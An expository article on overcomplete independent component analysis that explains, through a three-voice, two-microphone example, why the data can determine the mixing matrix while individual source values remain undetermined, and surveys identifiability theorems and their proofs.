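# Identifying the mixing matrix versus recovering the sources in overcomplete independent component analysis

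## What are the two problems in a mixture with more sources than sensors?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical technique for separating mixed signals. It models each observation as a weighted sum of hidden variables, called sources, with unknown weights, and assumes that the sources are independent of one another. Researchers have applied it to speech recordings, electrical recordings of the brain, images and the search for causal relations among variables.

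The tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) opens with the cocktail-party problem, the usual introduction to the subject. Two people talk at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances between speakers and microphones. The aim is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. A third speaker changes the problem, because the two recordings now contain three voices.

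Let x be the vector of the M values that the microphones record at one moment, s the vector of the N source values at that moment, and A the mixing matrix, an M×N matrix of weights. Then x = As = a₁s₁ + … + a_N s_N, where a_j, the jth column of A, is the direction in which source j enters the data. The model is overcomplete when N is greater than M. It treats each moment as an independent draw from the same distribution, so the order of the moments doesn't matter.

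A small overcomplete case will serve for calculations. Let A have the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so that

x₁ = s₁ + s₃
x₂ = s₂ + s₃.

The first voice reaches only the first microphone, the second voice only the second, and the third voice reaches both at equal strength.

A mixture can easily have more sources than sensors, because sensor noise with independent components can be modeled as extra sources. Comon and De Lathauwer point this out in their chapter on such mixtures in *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications* (Comon and Jutten, 2009). For example, two voices recorded by two microphones, each with its own separate hiss, make four sources but only two sensors.

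### Independence and non-Gaussianity

Two variables are independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Their joint density is then the product p(s₁, s₂) = p₁(s₁)p₂(s₂), and for N sources it is a product of N factors. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of variables that takes each of the values (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0) with probability 1/4. The correlation is zero, but whenever one variable is nonzero the other must be zero. Mixing destroys independence. In the running example, s₃ enters both recordings, so x₁ and x₂ have a covariance equal to the variance of s₃. Real data may not satisfy full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) notes growing interest in weaker assumptions, in econometrics among other fields, but also that weakening them too far makes it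 impossible to determine A.

The sources also have to be non-Gaussian, with at most limited exceptions. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with mean zero and variance one depends only on s₁² + s₂², so a rotation leaves it unchanged. If A is a rotation, x has the same distribution whatever the angle, and no amount of data will reveal the angle. If the two sources are uniformly distributed instead, their joint density is constant over a square, which the mixing turns into a parallelogram with edges parallel to the columns of A. Hyvärinen and Oja plot this for a matrix with columns (2,2) and (3,1). They note that estimating A from the edges would be a poor method because it works only for uniform sources, but the example shows that the shape of the whole cloud of observations contains information about A.

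### One matrix, many observations; one observation, many explanations

The same picture works with the three voices in the running example. If each source is uniform between 0 and 1, the recorded pairs (x₁, x₂) fill a hexagon with corners (0,0), (1,0), (2,1), (2,2), (1,2) and (0,1). Its sides run in the directions of the three columns, (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1). Anyone with enough observations can read these directions off the outline.

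The source values (1,1,0), (0,0,1) and (½,½,½) all produce the observation x = (1,1) in the middle of the hexagon. The first two people might have been speaking, or only the third, or all three at half strength, and we cannot tell which from this observation, even if we know A exactly.

These are the two problems. Finding A is a question about the distribution of x, which many observations together reveal. Finding s, or source recovery, is a question about one observation, and further observations bear on it only through what they teach about A and about how the sources behave in general. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the formal definition that belongs to the first problem. A model with parameter θ is identifiable if two different parameter values never produce the same distribution of the data:

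P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

This is a property of the model and does not depend on the estimation method or on the source values that produced a particular x.

When there are as many sensors as sources, the difference between the two problems hardly matters. If A is square and invertible, then s = A⁻¹x, so one matrix multiplication recovers the sources once A is known. This is why people confuse the two problems. Hyvärinen and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field, "by slight abuse of terminology", also speak of the identifiability of the sources. They explain that this does little harm when M is at least N and there is no noise, as in their setting, because A then yields s through the pseudo-inverse, which extends the ordinary inverse to matrices with more rows than columns. The usage is wrong when A has more columns than rows, because A then has no left inverse, meaning no W with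 WA = I. Comon and De Lathauwer therefore restrict their chapter to finding A.

Some applications need only A. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, mention causal inference, where the entries of A encode which variable influences which, and image decomposition, where the columns of A are the component images. Other applications need s, such as finding out what a particular speaker said at a particular time.

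### What no method can determine

The hexagon leaves something open even about A. A side of length 1 in the direction (1,0) may come from the column (1,0) and a source that ranges over an interval of length 1. It may equally come from the column (2,0) and a source that ranges over an interval half as long. Nor does anything in the data make one of the three directions the first. To write this down for any A, let Λ be a diagonal matrix with nonzero diagonal entries and P a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Then

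x = As = (AΛP)(P⁻¹Λ⁻¹s).

The right-hand side is again a mixing matrix times a source vector. The new sources are the old ones, renumbered and each multiplied by its own constant, so they are still independent and the new pair also satisfies the model. In the running example, Λ = diag(2, 1, −1) without any reordering gives the columns (2,0), (0,1), (−1,−1) and the sources s₁/2, s₂, −s₃, and the recordings do not change. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, calls this freedom of order and scale the fundamental indeterminacy. A common convention gives every source unit variance, which still leaves the signs and the order free.

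Collinear columns, where one column is a multiple of another, cause a separate difficulty. Suppose a fourth speaker's voice reaches the two microphones in the same proportion as the third's, but twice as loud, so that a₄ = (2,2). Then

a₃s₃ + a₄s₄ = (1,1)(s₃ + 2s₄).

The data depend on s₃ and s₄ only through the sum s₃ + 2s₄. This sum is independent of s₁ and s₂, so a model with three sources fits the recordings exactly as well as the model with four. More generally, Comon and De Lathauwer merge Q collinear columns into one, which reduces the number of sources from N to N − Q + 1, and the weights within the merged source remain unknown without further assumptions.

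If collinear columns were allowed, some sources could also be split into several independent sources. A Poisson variable with mean 2 has the same distribution as the sum of two independent Poisson variables with mean 1, and each of those can be split again, without end. Eriksson notes that the same holds for other infinitely divisible distributions, such as the Cauchy and gamma distributions. The number of sources would then have no definite value. The solution is to merge all collinear columns at the start and require that no two columns of A be collinear. Eriksson calls a pair (A, s) that meets this requirement a reduced representation of x. A reduced representation is proper if it also satisfies the model's other assumptions about the sources. For instance, if the model rules out Gaussian sources, a representation that uses them is not proper.

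### Separable, identifiable, unique

Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen used this vocabulary in a 2004 letter to define three properties one might want a mixture to have. Eriksson's thesis summarises the letter.

A model is *separable* if there is a matrix W for which Wx has N independent components, and if every such W returns the sources up to the fundamental indeterminacy:

Wx = ΛPs for some diagonal Λ and permutation P.

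The same W works on every observation, so this definition concerns source values.

A model is *identifiable* if, for any two proper representations (A, s) and (B, r) of x, the matrices A and B have the same columns up to order and scale. This means that every column of A is collinear with some column of B, and vice versa. No two columns within either matrix are collinear, so A and B must have the same number of columns. Identifiability therefore also determines the number of sources.

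A model is *unique* if it is identifiable and the sources in any two proper representations have the same distributions up to order, location and scale. That is, after a suitable renumbering, r_j has the same distribution as c_j s_j + d_j for some constants c_j ≠ 0 and d_j. The values of the sources need not be unique. For example, in a unique model we may learn how often the third speaker is silent and how loud that voice tends to be, but still be unable to tell whether the third speaker is talking now.

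The running example shows why the constants d_j are needed. Adding a fixed number c to s₁ and s₂ and subtracting it from s₃ leaves both recordings unchanged, because c cancels in each sum. The sources also stay independent, because a constant shift creates no dependence. So we cannot find the average levels of the three sources from the recordings, even if we can find the shapes of their distributions. Eriksson remarks that in a separable model the location can be found too, up to scaling.

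Every separable model is unique, and every unique model is identifiable, but neither converse holds. A model with more sources than sensors is never separable.

Before 2004, the main results covered mixtures with no more sources than sensors (N ≤ M). *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) proved that a model with an invertible A and no constant sources is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. According to Eriksson, Comon's results covered both identification and separation for sources with finite variance. Eriksson and Koivunen dropped the finite-variance condition and studied the overcomplete case.

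Comon's result follows from a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich found in the early 1950s: if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose an invertible W gives independent outputs y = Wx, and let G = WA, so that y = Gs. A source that appears in two outputs must be Gaussian. At most one source is Gaussian, so every column of G, except perhaps that source's column, has a single nonzero entry, and these entries lie in different rows because G is invertible. If the Gaussian source's column had two nonzero entries, two outputs would share only that source and would be correlated. So each output contains exactly one source, and y = ΛPs.

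The argument gives both A and s, which is perhaps another reason why people treat finding them as one problem. But it requires G = WA to be invertible. When N exceeds M, this N×N matrix has rank at most M, so it is singular and the argument does not apply.

### A formula for the distribution of a mixture

Overcomplete models therefore require a tool that does not invert A. The characteristic function of x is φ_x(u) = E[exp(i u·x)], where u is a vector of M real numbers and i is the imaginary unit. Every distribution has a characteristic function, which uniquely determines the distribution. Its logarithm, ψ_x(u) = log φ_x(u), is called the second characteristic function and is well defined near u = 0 because φ_x is continuous and φ_x(0) = 1.

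For a mixture, u·x = u·As = Σ_j (a_j·u)s_j, and so

ψ_x(u) = log E[exp(i Σ_j (a_j·u)s_j)]
= log Π_j E[exp(i (a_j·u)s_j)]
= Σ_j ψ_j(a_j·u),

where ψ_j is the second characteristic function of source j. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The second line then uses independence, which lets the expectation of that product split into a product of expectations, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In the running example,

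ψ_x(u₁, u₂) = ψ₁(u₁) + ψ₂(u₂) + ψ₃(u₁ + u₂).

Comon and De Lathauwer call this the core equation, and it restates the search for A as a problem about functions. One can estimate the left-hand side from data. The task is to write it as a sum of single-variable functions, and the directions along which those functions vary are the columns of A. Everything in the equation is an average over the whole distribution, so the source values behind any one observation do not appear in it.

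The equation also shows what goes wrong with Gaussian sources. A Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² has ψ(t) = −σ²t²/2. If all three sources in the example are Gaussian with variance one, then

ψ_x(u₁, u₂) = −(u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂²) = −(u₁ + u₂/2)² − ¾u₂².

The last expression belongs to a mixture of two Gaussian sources, with variances 2 and 3/2 and columns (1,½) and (0,1). This mixture produces data with exactly the same distribution as the three-source mixture, but it lacks two of the three original directions. Quadratic terms can always be regrouped in this way. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, quoted in the handbook chapter, a second characteristic function that is a polynomial has degree at most 2 and belongs to a Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source therefore always contributes a non-quadratic term, and identifiability is the question of whether that term is enough to determine the source's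 column.

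## When does the data determine the mixing matrix?

When no source is Gaussian, the non-quadratic terms are enough. This is the main case of the identifiability theorem in Eriksson and Koivunen's 2004 letter. The theorem, as Eriksson restates it, concerns mixtures x = As in which no two columns of A are collinear. Such a model is identifiable if

- no source is Gaussian, or
- A has full column rank and at most one source is Gaussian.

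Constant sources are also excluded, since a constant counts as a Gaussian with variance zero.

Full column rank means that the columns of A are linearly independent, which requires N ≤ M, so an overcomplete mixture has to rely on having no Gaussian sources. Two sensors then suffice in principle for any number of sources, because any number of columns can point in different directions in a plane. One sensor is never enough for more than one source, since with M = 1 all columns are collinear. If twenty people talk in a room with two microphones, and each voice reaches the microphones in a different ratio, the joint distribution of the two recordings determines all twenty ratios and the number of speakers.

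### The proof

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives a self-contained proof, which the steps below follow. Suppose that (A, s) and (B, r) are two representations of the same x, with N and K sources, and that neither matrix has collinear columns. Let ψ_j be the second characteristic function of s_j, and χ_l that of r_l. The sum formula for ψ_x holds for both representations. Subtracting one from the other gives

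Σ_j ψ_j(a_j·u) − Σ_l χ_l(b_l·u) = 0

for all u near zero. Now suppose that a₁ is collinear with no column of B. It isn't collinear with any other column of A either, so no other term in the equation has the direction a₁. The plan is to cancel all the other terms and see what is left for ψ₁.

Subtracting the equation at u from the equation at u + h, where h is a small vector, turns a term ψ(d·u) into ψ(d·u + d·h) − ψ(d·u), which is zero if h is perpendicular to d. Because a₁ and d are not collinear, we can always choose an h that is perpendicular to d but not to a₁, so the term with ψ₁ remains. In the plane, h is d turned by a right angle. Each subtraction removes one unwanted term, so N + K − 1 of them leave only the term with ψ₁.

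The running example shows how this goes. Could a matrix B with columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2) produce the same data as A? If so, then

ψ₁(u₁) + ψ₂(u₂) + ψ₃(u₁ + u₂) − χ₁(u₁) − χ₂(u₂) − χ₃(u₁ + 2u₂) = 0.

The column (1,1) has no partner in B. The shift h = (0, p) cancels ψ₁ and χ₁, the shift (q, 0) cancels ψ₂ and χ₂, and the shift (2w, −w) cancels χ₃ because 2w − 2w = 0. These shifts change u₁ + u₂, the argument of ψ₃, by p, q and w. Writing t for u₁ + u₂, we are left with

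ψ₃(t+p+q+w) − ψ₃(t+p+q) − ψ₃(t+p+w) − ψ₃(t+q+w) + ψ₃(t+p) + ψ₃(t+q) + ψ₃(t+w) − ψ₃(t) = 0

for all small t, p, q and w. This is a third difference, the discrete counterpart of a third derivative. If ψ₃ has a third derivative, then dividing by pqw and letting the steps shrink shows that the derivative is zero. So ψ₃ is a polynomial of degree at most 2 near zero, and s₃ is Gaussian. If s₃ is not Gaussian, B cannot have produced the data.

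But we have not assumed that ψ₃ has a third derivative. Forré closes this gap by proving a local form of Maurice Fréchet's 1909 result that a continuous function whose mth differences all vanish is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. Averaging a function over short intervals makes it smoother, and the vanishing differences let us write the function as a combination of its own averages, so it must already be smooth. The differences must vanish as the step size varies. For example, sin(2πt) has zero difference for a step of exactly 1 but is not a polynomial. The steps can vary in this proof because a shorter h is still perpendicular to d.

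By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, a polynomial of any degree makes s₁ Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption. The argument therefore holds even with many sources, when the bound on the degree is weak. For example, comparing two models with ten sources each takes 19 differences, which allows a polynomial of degree 18. It follows that every column of A is collinear with a column of B. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that every column of B is collinear with a column of A, so the matrices agree up to the order and scale of their columns.

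This argument places little restriction on M. It requires a vector perpendicular to d but not to a₁, and two dimensions are enough for that. It also doesn't require inverting A, the step that restricted the argument for square mixtures.

Kagan, Linnik and Rao proved the key step in a 1973 monograph that predates ICA. Their version allows Gaussian sources and states that if a column in one representation is not collinear with any column in the other, its source is Gaussian. Forré points out that the Darmois–Skitovich theorem is the special case M = 2. Suppose the weighted sums y₁ = Σ α_j s_j and y₂ = Σ β_j s_j are independent. Then the vector (y₁, y₂) has two representations, one with the identity matrix and sources y₁ and y₂, the other with columns (α_j, β_j) and sources s_j. A column with two nonzero entries is collinear with neither (1,0) nor (0,1), so its source is Gaussian. If several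 such columns are collinear, the argument applies to the weighted sum of their sources, and by a theorem of Cramér, a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every one of them is.

### How many observations "in principle" can mean

The theorem assumes that the exact distribution of x is known, but in practice there is only a finite sample. Eriksson asked about the practical limits in 2004 and linked them to the central limit theorem. Each recording is a sum of many independent terms, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian, which contains no information about the columns.

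Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, answer this question for one family of mixtures with two sensors. All N sources have the same known, symmetric, non-Gaussian distribution. The columns of the mixing matrix have the same known length and point in directions spaced 180°/N apart, so the only unknown is the angle by which the whole set is rotated. This angle matters only up to one spacing, because rotating the columns by 180°/N reorders them and flips the sign of one, which doesn't change the distribution of the data.

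With ten sources the spacing is 18°. Suppose we want to estimate the angle to within 4.5° with a probability of at least 75%, whatever the true angle. A coin flip between the two halves of the possible range would succeed half the time. Xiao and colleagues calculate that reaching 75% takes at least about 60.3 million observations. They also construct an estimator that is guaranteed to reach it with 256 times as many, or about 15 billion. The required number grows exponentially with N. For this source distribution, their bounds imply that each additional source eventually multiplies it by between 4.6 and 21.

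Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of non-Gaussianity based on fourth powers, is 4 for each source, 0.6 for the mixture and 0 for a Gaussian, so the mixture is not obviously close to Gaussian. But its kurtosis is the same in every direction. For a unit vector v, the kurtosis depends on the columns through Σ_j (a_j·v)⁴, and with three or more equally spaced columns this sum is the same for all v. The same symmetry removes the dependence on direction from higher-order cumulants, which are, up to constant factors, the Taylor coefficients of ψ_x. With ten sources, the first cumulant that depends on direction has order 20.

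This cancellation comes from the equal spacing, so the figure of 60 million need not hold for other matrices with ten columns. The figure is for the case where only one number in the model is unknown. Estimating the source distribution, the lengths and the spacing as well requires at least as many observations.

### Identifiable among which models?

The proof uses the non-Gaussianity of s to show that every column of A appears in B. To show that B has no further columns, it needs r to be non-Gaussian as well. If the rival model may have Gaussian sources, B can contain extra columns, and Eriksson gives an example where it does. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and non-Gaussian, let g₁ and g₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and let

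x₁ = z₁ + g₁ + g₂
x₂ = z₂ + g₁ − g₂.

The sum g₁ + g₂ and the difference g₁ − g₂ are uncorrelated Gaussians, so they are independent. The data therefore have a representation in which the mixing matrix is the identity and the sources are z₁ + g₁ + g₂ and z₂ + g₁ − g₂. By Cramér's theorem, neither source is Gaussian. The identity is therefore the only possible mixing matrix among models without Gaussian sources, up to the order and scale of its columns.

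But the Gaussian part (g₁ + g₂, g₁ − g₂) has the same distribution after any rotation. For every angle θ, the vector

z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0, 1) + √2 g₁(cos θ, −sin θ) + √2 g₂(sin θ, cos θ)

has the same distribution as x. This is a mixture of four sources, two of them Gaussian, and for all but a few angles no two of its columns are collinear. So we have infinitely many four-source models for data that also have a two-source model. The definition of identifiability avoids the problem by comparing only proper representations, the ones that satisfy the model's own assumptions. This means that the theorem cannot tell an analyst whether two sources or four produced the data. It says that if there were no Gaussian sources, there were two, with these columns.

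The columns (1,0) and (0,1) do not depend on the class of models, however. They appear in all these matrices because, by the result of Kagan, Linnik and Rao, the column of a non-Gaussian source has a collinear column in every representation. Only the columns of Gaussian sources are in doubt. Forré proves a corresponding theorem for x = As + e, where the sources are non-Gaussian and e is independent Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix, known or unknown, including noise that is correlated between sensors. As long as no two columns of A are collinear, the distribution of x still determines A and the number of non-Gaussian sources, even when N is greater than M. In the cocktail-party problem, for example, the voices' columns are as well determined with Gaussian hiss from the microphones as without it.

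### Two Gaussian sources

What happens to the columns of the Gaussian sources themselves? If there are two of them, the columns are never determined, whatever A is. Wang and Seigal show this by replacing the two sources with two other combinations of them that are also independent. Let s₁ and s₂ in the running example be Gaussian with variance one, and let s₃ be non-Gaussian. Define

v₁ = s₁ + 2s₂ and v₂ = 2s₁ − s₂.

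Their covariance is 2 − 2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables this is enough for independence, so v₁, v₂ and s₃ are independent. Solving for the old sources gives s₁ = (v₁ + 2v₂)/5 and s₂ = (2v₁ − v₂)/5, and therefore

x = (1,2)·v₁/5 + (2,−1)·v₂/5 + (1,1)·s₃.

The columns have changed from (1,0) and (0,1) to (1,2) and (2,−1), but x is the same. Only non-Gaussian sources avoid this ambiguity, because zero covariance does not imply independence for them.

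The number of sources can change too, as it did when all three were Gaussian. If we use s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ instead, one of the new columns is (½,½), which is collinear with a₃. Merging the two leaves

x = (1,1)·(s₃ + (s₁ + s₂)/2) + (1,−1)·(s₁ − s₂)/2,

a mixture of two independent sources. Three voices at two microphones can thus be indistinguishable from two voices, if two of the three are Gaussian.

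### One Gaussian source

That leaves mixtures with exactly one Gaussian source. Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem covers them if A has full column rank. For overcomplete mixtures, Eriksson writes that even one Gaussian source is "too much". Wang and Seigal asked for which matrices A a single Gaussian source prevents the data from determining A.

They define identifiability as a property of the matrix alone. A is identifiable if the distribution of As determines A up to the order and scale of its columns, for every choice of independent non-constant sources s with at most one Gaussian among them. Any alternative model must have at most N sources and the same number of Gaussian sources as the original.

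Suppose s_N is Gaussian with variance one. The other columns are already determined, so a rival matrix B can differ from A only in its last column, b. If we give the rival's Gaussian source variance one too and match the scales of the other columns, subtracting the two sum formulas gives, apart from terms that only shift the means,

Σ_{j<N} (ψ_j − χ_j)(a_j·u) = ½(a_N·u)² − ½(b·u)².

The right-hand side is a polynomial. By another lemma of Kagan, Linnik and Rao, each difference ψ_j − χ_j is then a polynomial near zero. Let −½λ_j t² be its quadratic term. Comparing the quadratic terms on both sides gives

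(b·u)² = (a_N·u)² + Σ_{j<N} λ_j (a_j·u)².

Since (b·u)² = uᵀbbᵀu, this is the same as the matrix equation

bbᵀ = a_N a_Nᵀ + Σ_{j<N} λ_j a_j a_jᵀ.

A matrix of the form bbᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. If the linear span of a₁a₁ᵀ, …, a_N a_Nᵀ contains no matrix of this form except multiples of these N matrices, then b must be collinear with a column of A, and a_N is the only column left.

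The converse holds too. If the span contains a further matrix bbᵀ, Wang and Seigal construct two models whose observations have the same distribution. They choose a source with a positive coefficient to be Gaussian and scale that coefficient to one. Both models start with the same non-Gaussian variables as their other sources. Where λ_j is positive, they add an independent Gaussian with variance λ_j to s_j; where it is negative, they add one with variance |λ_j| to r_j. These additions exactly offset the difference between a_N and b. So a matrix without collinear columns is identifiable if and only if the span contains no further bbᵀ. Wang and Seigal first gave this criterion in a 2024 preprint, and it is unchanged in the version *Bernoulli* published in 2026.

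A Gaussian source contributes only a quadratic term to ψ_x, so terms beyond second order cannot help to find its column. This is why the condition does not involve third or fourth powers of the columns.

The criterion agrees with the older theorem when A has full column rank. A then has a left inverse W, and multiplying bbᵀ = Σ λ_j a_j a_jᵀ by W on the left and Wᵀ on the right gives diag(λ₁, …, λ_N). This matrix has rank one, like bbᵀ, so only one λ_j is nonzero and bbᵀ is a multiple of the corresponding a_j a_jᵀ.

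### The column (1,2)

The running example fails the criterion. The three matrices are

a₁a₁ᵀ = [1 0; 0 0], a₂a₂ᵀ = [0 0; 0 1], a₃a₃ᵀ = [1 1; 1 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Take b = (1,2), so that bbᵀ = [1 2; 2 4]. Only a₃a₃ᵀ has entries off the diagonal, so its coefficient must be 2. This puts 2 in both places on the diagonal, where we need 1 and 4, and the coefficients of a₁a₁ᵀ and a₂a₂ᵀ must correct this by −1 and 2:

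bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

If we move the negative term to the other side, we get

bbᵀ + a₁a₁ᵀ = 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ,

and both sides are now possible covariance matrices of Gaussian variables. Wang and Seigal use this to write down a pair of models. Let e₁ and e₂ be exponentially distributed with mean one, let g₁ and g₂ be standard Gaussians, and let all four be independent.

| | Columns | Sources |
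|---|---|---|
| First model | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂, g₁ + g₂ |
| Second model | (1,0), (0,1), (1,2) | e₁ + g₁, e₂, g₂ |

In both models, x₁ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂ and x₂ = e₂ + 2g₂. The sources are independent in both, since g₂ − g₁ and g₁ + g₂ are uncorrelated Gaussians. The third voice is equally loud at both microphones in the first model, but twice as loud at the second microphone in the second model. Because both models produce the same x₁ and x₂, we cannot tell them apart with any amount of data.

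There is nothing special about (1,2). The three matrices span the whole three-dimensional space of symmetric 2×2 matrices, so any b will do:

bbᵀ = (b₁² − b₁b₂)a₁a₁ᵀ + (b₂² − b₁b₂)a₂a₂ᵀ + b₁b₂ a₃a₃ᵀ.

The same is true of any three columns in the plane if no two are collinear. So no overcomplete matrix with two sensors is identifiable in Wang and Seigal's sense, and Eriksson's remark still holds.

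This is a statement about the worst case over all sources, and for particular sources the data may still determine A. The pair of models above works because e₂ − g₁ + g₂ contains a Gaussian part that the second model can put elsewhere. Suppose instead that s₁ and s₂ are uniform and that s₃ is Gaussian with variance σ². A uniform variable is bounded, so it cannot be the sum of some variable and an independent Gaussian. This rules out positive values for λ₁ and λ₂. Comparing the entries of

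bbᵀ = σ²a₃a₃ᵀ + λ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + λ₂a₂a₂ᵀ

gives b₁b₂ = σ², b₁² = σ² + λ₁ ≤ b₁b₂ and b₂² = σ² + λ₂ ≤ b₁b₂. Adding the two inequalities gives (b₁ − b₂)² ≤ 0, so b₁ = b₂, and b is collinear with (1,1) after all. With two uniform voices and one Gaussian voice, the data determine the whole matrix.

### How many sources can there be?

With more than two sensors, overcomplete matrices can pass the criterion. Wang and Seigal give an example with four sensors and six sources, whose columns are the four coordinate vectors together with (1,1,1,0) and (0,1,1,1). They check it with computer algebra, but it can also be done by hand. Let λ₅ and λ₆ be the coefficients of the last two columns. The entries of bbᵀ off the diagonal must then satisfy

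b₁b₂ = b₁b₃ = λ₅, b₂b₄ = b₃b₄ = λ₆, b₂b₃ = λ₅ + λ₆, b₁b₄ = 0.

The last equation implies that b₁ or b₄ is zero. Suppose b₄ = 0. Then λ₆ = 0, and the three products b₁b₂, b₁b₃ and b₂b₃ are equal. If they are nonzero, then b₁ = b₂ = b₃ and b is collinear with (1,1,1,0). If they are zero, then b has only one nonzero entry and is collinear with a coordinate vector. The case b₁ = 0 is symmetric. So b is always collinear with one of the six columns, and the data determine all six even if one of the sources is Gaussian.

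For larger matrices, Wang and Seigal give thresholds that depend only on M and N and hold for generic matrices, meaning all matrices outside a lower-dimensional exceptional set. A matrix with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution is generic with probability one. A generic matrix is identifiable if N is at most M(M−1)/2, and also in two special cases, M = N = 2 and M = 3, N = 4. It is not identifiable if N is greater than M(M−1)/2 + 1. When N equals M(M−1)/2 + 1, outside the special cases, the answer depends on the remainder when M is divided by 4. If the remainder is 0 or 1, the matrix is not identifiable. If it is 2 or 3, some generic matrices are identifiable and others are not, and a random matrix has a positive probability of being either kind.

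| Sensors | Identifiable | Depends on the matrix | Not identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 2 sources | – | 3 or more |
| 3 | up to 4 | – | 5 or more |
| 4 | up to 6 | – | 7 or more |
| 5 | up to 10 | – | 11 or more |
| 6 | up to 15 | 16 | 17 or more |
| 7 | up to 21 | 22 | 23 or more |
| 8 | up to 28 | – | 29 or more |

These thresholds apply only when one source may be Gaussian. Without Gaussian sources there is still no limit.

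The number M(M−1)/2 comes from counting dimensions. Symmetric M×M matrices form a space of dimension M(M+1)/2. Inside it, the multiples of rank-one matrices bbᵀ form a curved set of dimension M, and the matrices a_j a_jᵀ of N generic columns span a subspace of dimension N. As long as N + M ≤ M(M+1)/2, or equivalently N ≤ M(M−1)/2, the subspace meets the curved set only in the multiples of the N matrices a_j a_jᵀ.

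With one more source, the two sets meet in exactly 2^(M−1) matrices up to scale, if we allow complex entries. N of these come from the columns of A. For M = 3, there are 4 matrices and 4 columns, so none are left over, which explains the special case. For M = 4, there are 8 matrices and 7 columns. Non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, so the remaining matrix must be real, and it supplies a new b. For M = 5, there are 16 matrices and 11 columns, which leaves 5, an odd number, so at least one of them is real. For M = 6, there are 32 matrices and 16 columns. The remaining 16 may all be non-real, in which case A is identifiable, or some may be real, in which case it isn't.

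A matrix with special structure can be an exception to these thresholds in either direction. If three columns of A lie in one plane and no two of them are collinear, their matrices a_j a_jᵀ span all the symmetric matrices on that plane. The plane then behaves like the running example, and A is not identifiable however many sensors there are. In the other direction, Wang and Seigal construct a 4×8 matrix that is identifiable, although a generic matrix of this size is not. Checking a given matrix requires solving a system of quadratic equations in M − 1 unknowns, and no known algorithm does this in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

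## Why does knowing the matrix not give the source values?

Knowing the weights in the mixing matrix A is enough to recover two voices from two microphones, but not enough to recover three.

The separability theorem gives the exact conditions for overcoming it. In Eriksson's statement, a mixture x = As without collinear columns is separable if and only if

- A has full column rank, and
- at most one source is Gaussian.

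The identifiability theorem holds under either the same pair of conditions or the single condition that no source is Gaussian. When A lacks full column rank, having no Gaussian sources still lets us identify A, but it doesn't let us find a separating matrix W.

The condition on Gaussian sources matters only when A is unknown. If A is known, square and invertible, its inverse recovers all the sources, including the Gaussian ones.

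The rank condition matters even when A is known. Suppose a matrix W recovers the sources up to order and scale, so that Wx = ΛPs for every observation. Because x = As, this means (WA − ΛP)s = 0. A weighted sum of independent, non-constant sources is zero only if all its weights are zero, so WA must equal ΛP, which is invertible. But when N is greater than M, WA has rank at most M and is singular, so no such W exists.

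### A line of solutions

This argument rules out matrices, but a nonlinear function of x might conceivably do better. To see why it doesn't in general, consider the null space of A, the set of vectors n with An = 0. In the running example, An = 0 means n₁ + n₃ = 0 and n₂ + n₃ = 0, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1,1,−1). This is the shift that hides the average levels of the three sources. It also hides their values at each moment, because the source vectors that fit an observation x form a line,

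s = (x₁ − t, x₂ − t, t),

with one free number t. For x = (1,1) this is (1−t, 1−t, t), which includes the earlier explanations (1,1,0), at t = 0, and (0,0,1), at t = 1. Any procedure that returns one source vector for x = (1,1), however sophisticated, is right for one value of t and wrong for all the others.

For other matrices, the source values consistent with an observation form a flat set with the same dimension as the null space, which is at least N − M. With twenty voices and two microphones, each observation leaves 18 numbers undetermined.

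Knowledge about the sources can shorten the line. If every source lies between 0 and 1, as in the hexagon example, then t must lie between the largest of 0, x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 1 and the smallest of 1, x₁ and x₂. At the center of the hexagon, t can still take any value from 0 to 1, but at x = (1.8, 1.8) it is limited to values from 0.8 to 1. On the hexagon's outline, the line shrinks to a point. Along the bottom edge, for example, x₂ = 0 forces s₂ and s₃ to be zero, so s₁ = x₁. The outline, which reveals the columns of A, is also the only place where an observation determines the source values, and an observation falls exactly on it with probability zero. If the sources are sparse or discrete, typical observations can determine their values too.

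### Why more observations do not help

A recording of T observations supplies MT equations. The unknowns are the MN entries of A and the NT source values, so the number of unknowns exceeds the number of equations by

MN + (N − M)T.

In the square case the second term is zero. However long the recording is, the unknowns outnumber the equations only by the N² entries of A, and the independence of the sources determines those entries up to order and scale. When N is greater than M, the shortfall grows with every observation. After 1,000 observations in the running example, someone who knows A has 2,000 equations for 3,000 source values.

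A longer recording improves our estimate of A but does not shorten the line of solutions, because all observations share one A while each has its own t. The model treats observations as independent draws, so even learning t at one moment would not narrow down t at the next.

Real voices have some continuity from one moment to the next, which this model ignores. In their 2001 textbook, Hyvärinen, Juha Karhunen and Oja suggest using this time structure to improve source estimates in noisy mixtures, with a method that resembles the Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing quantity through noise. Using it requires an additional assumption about how the sources change over time.

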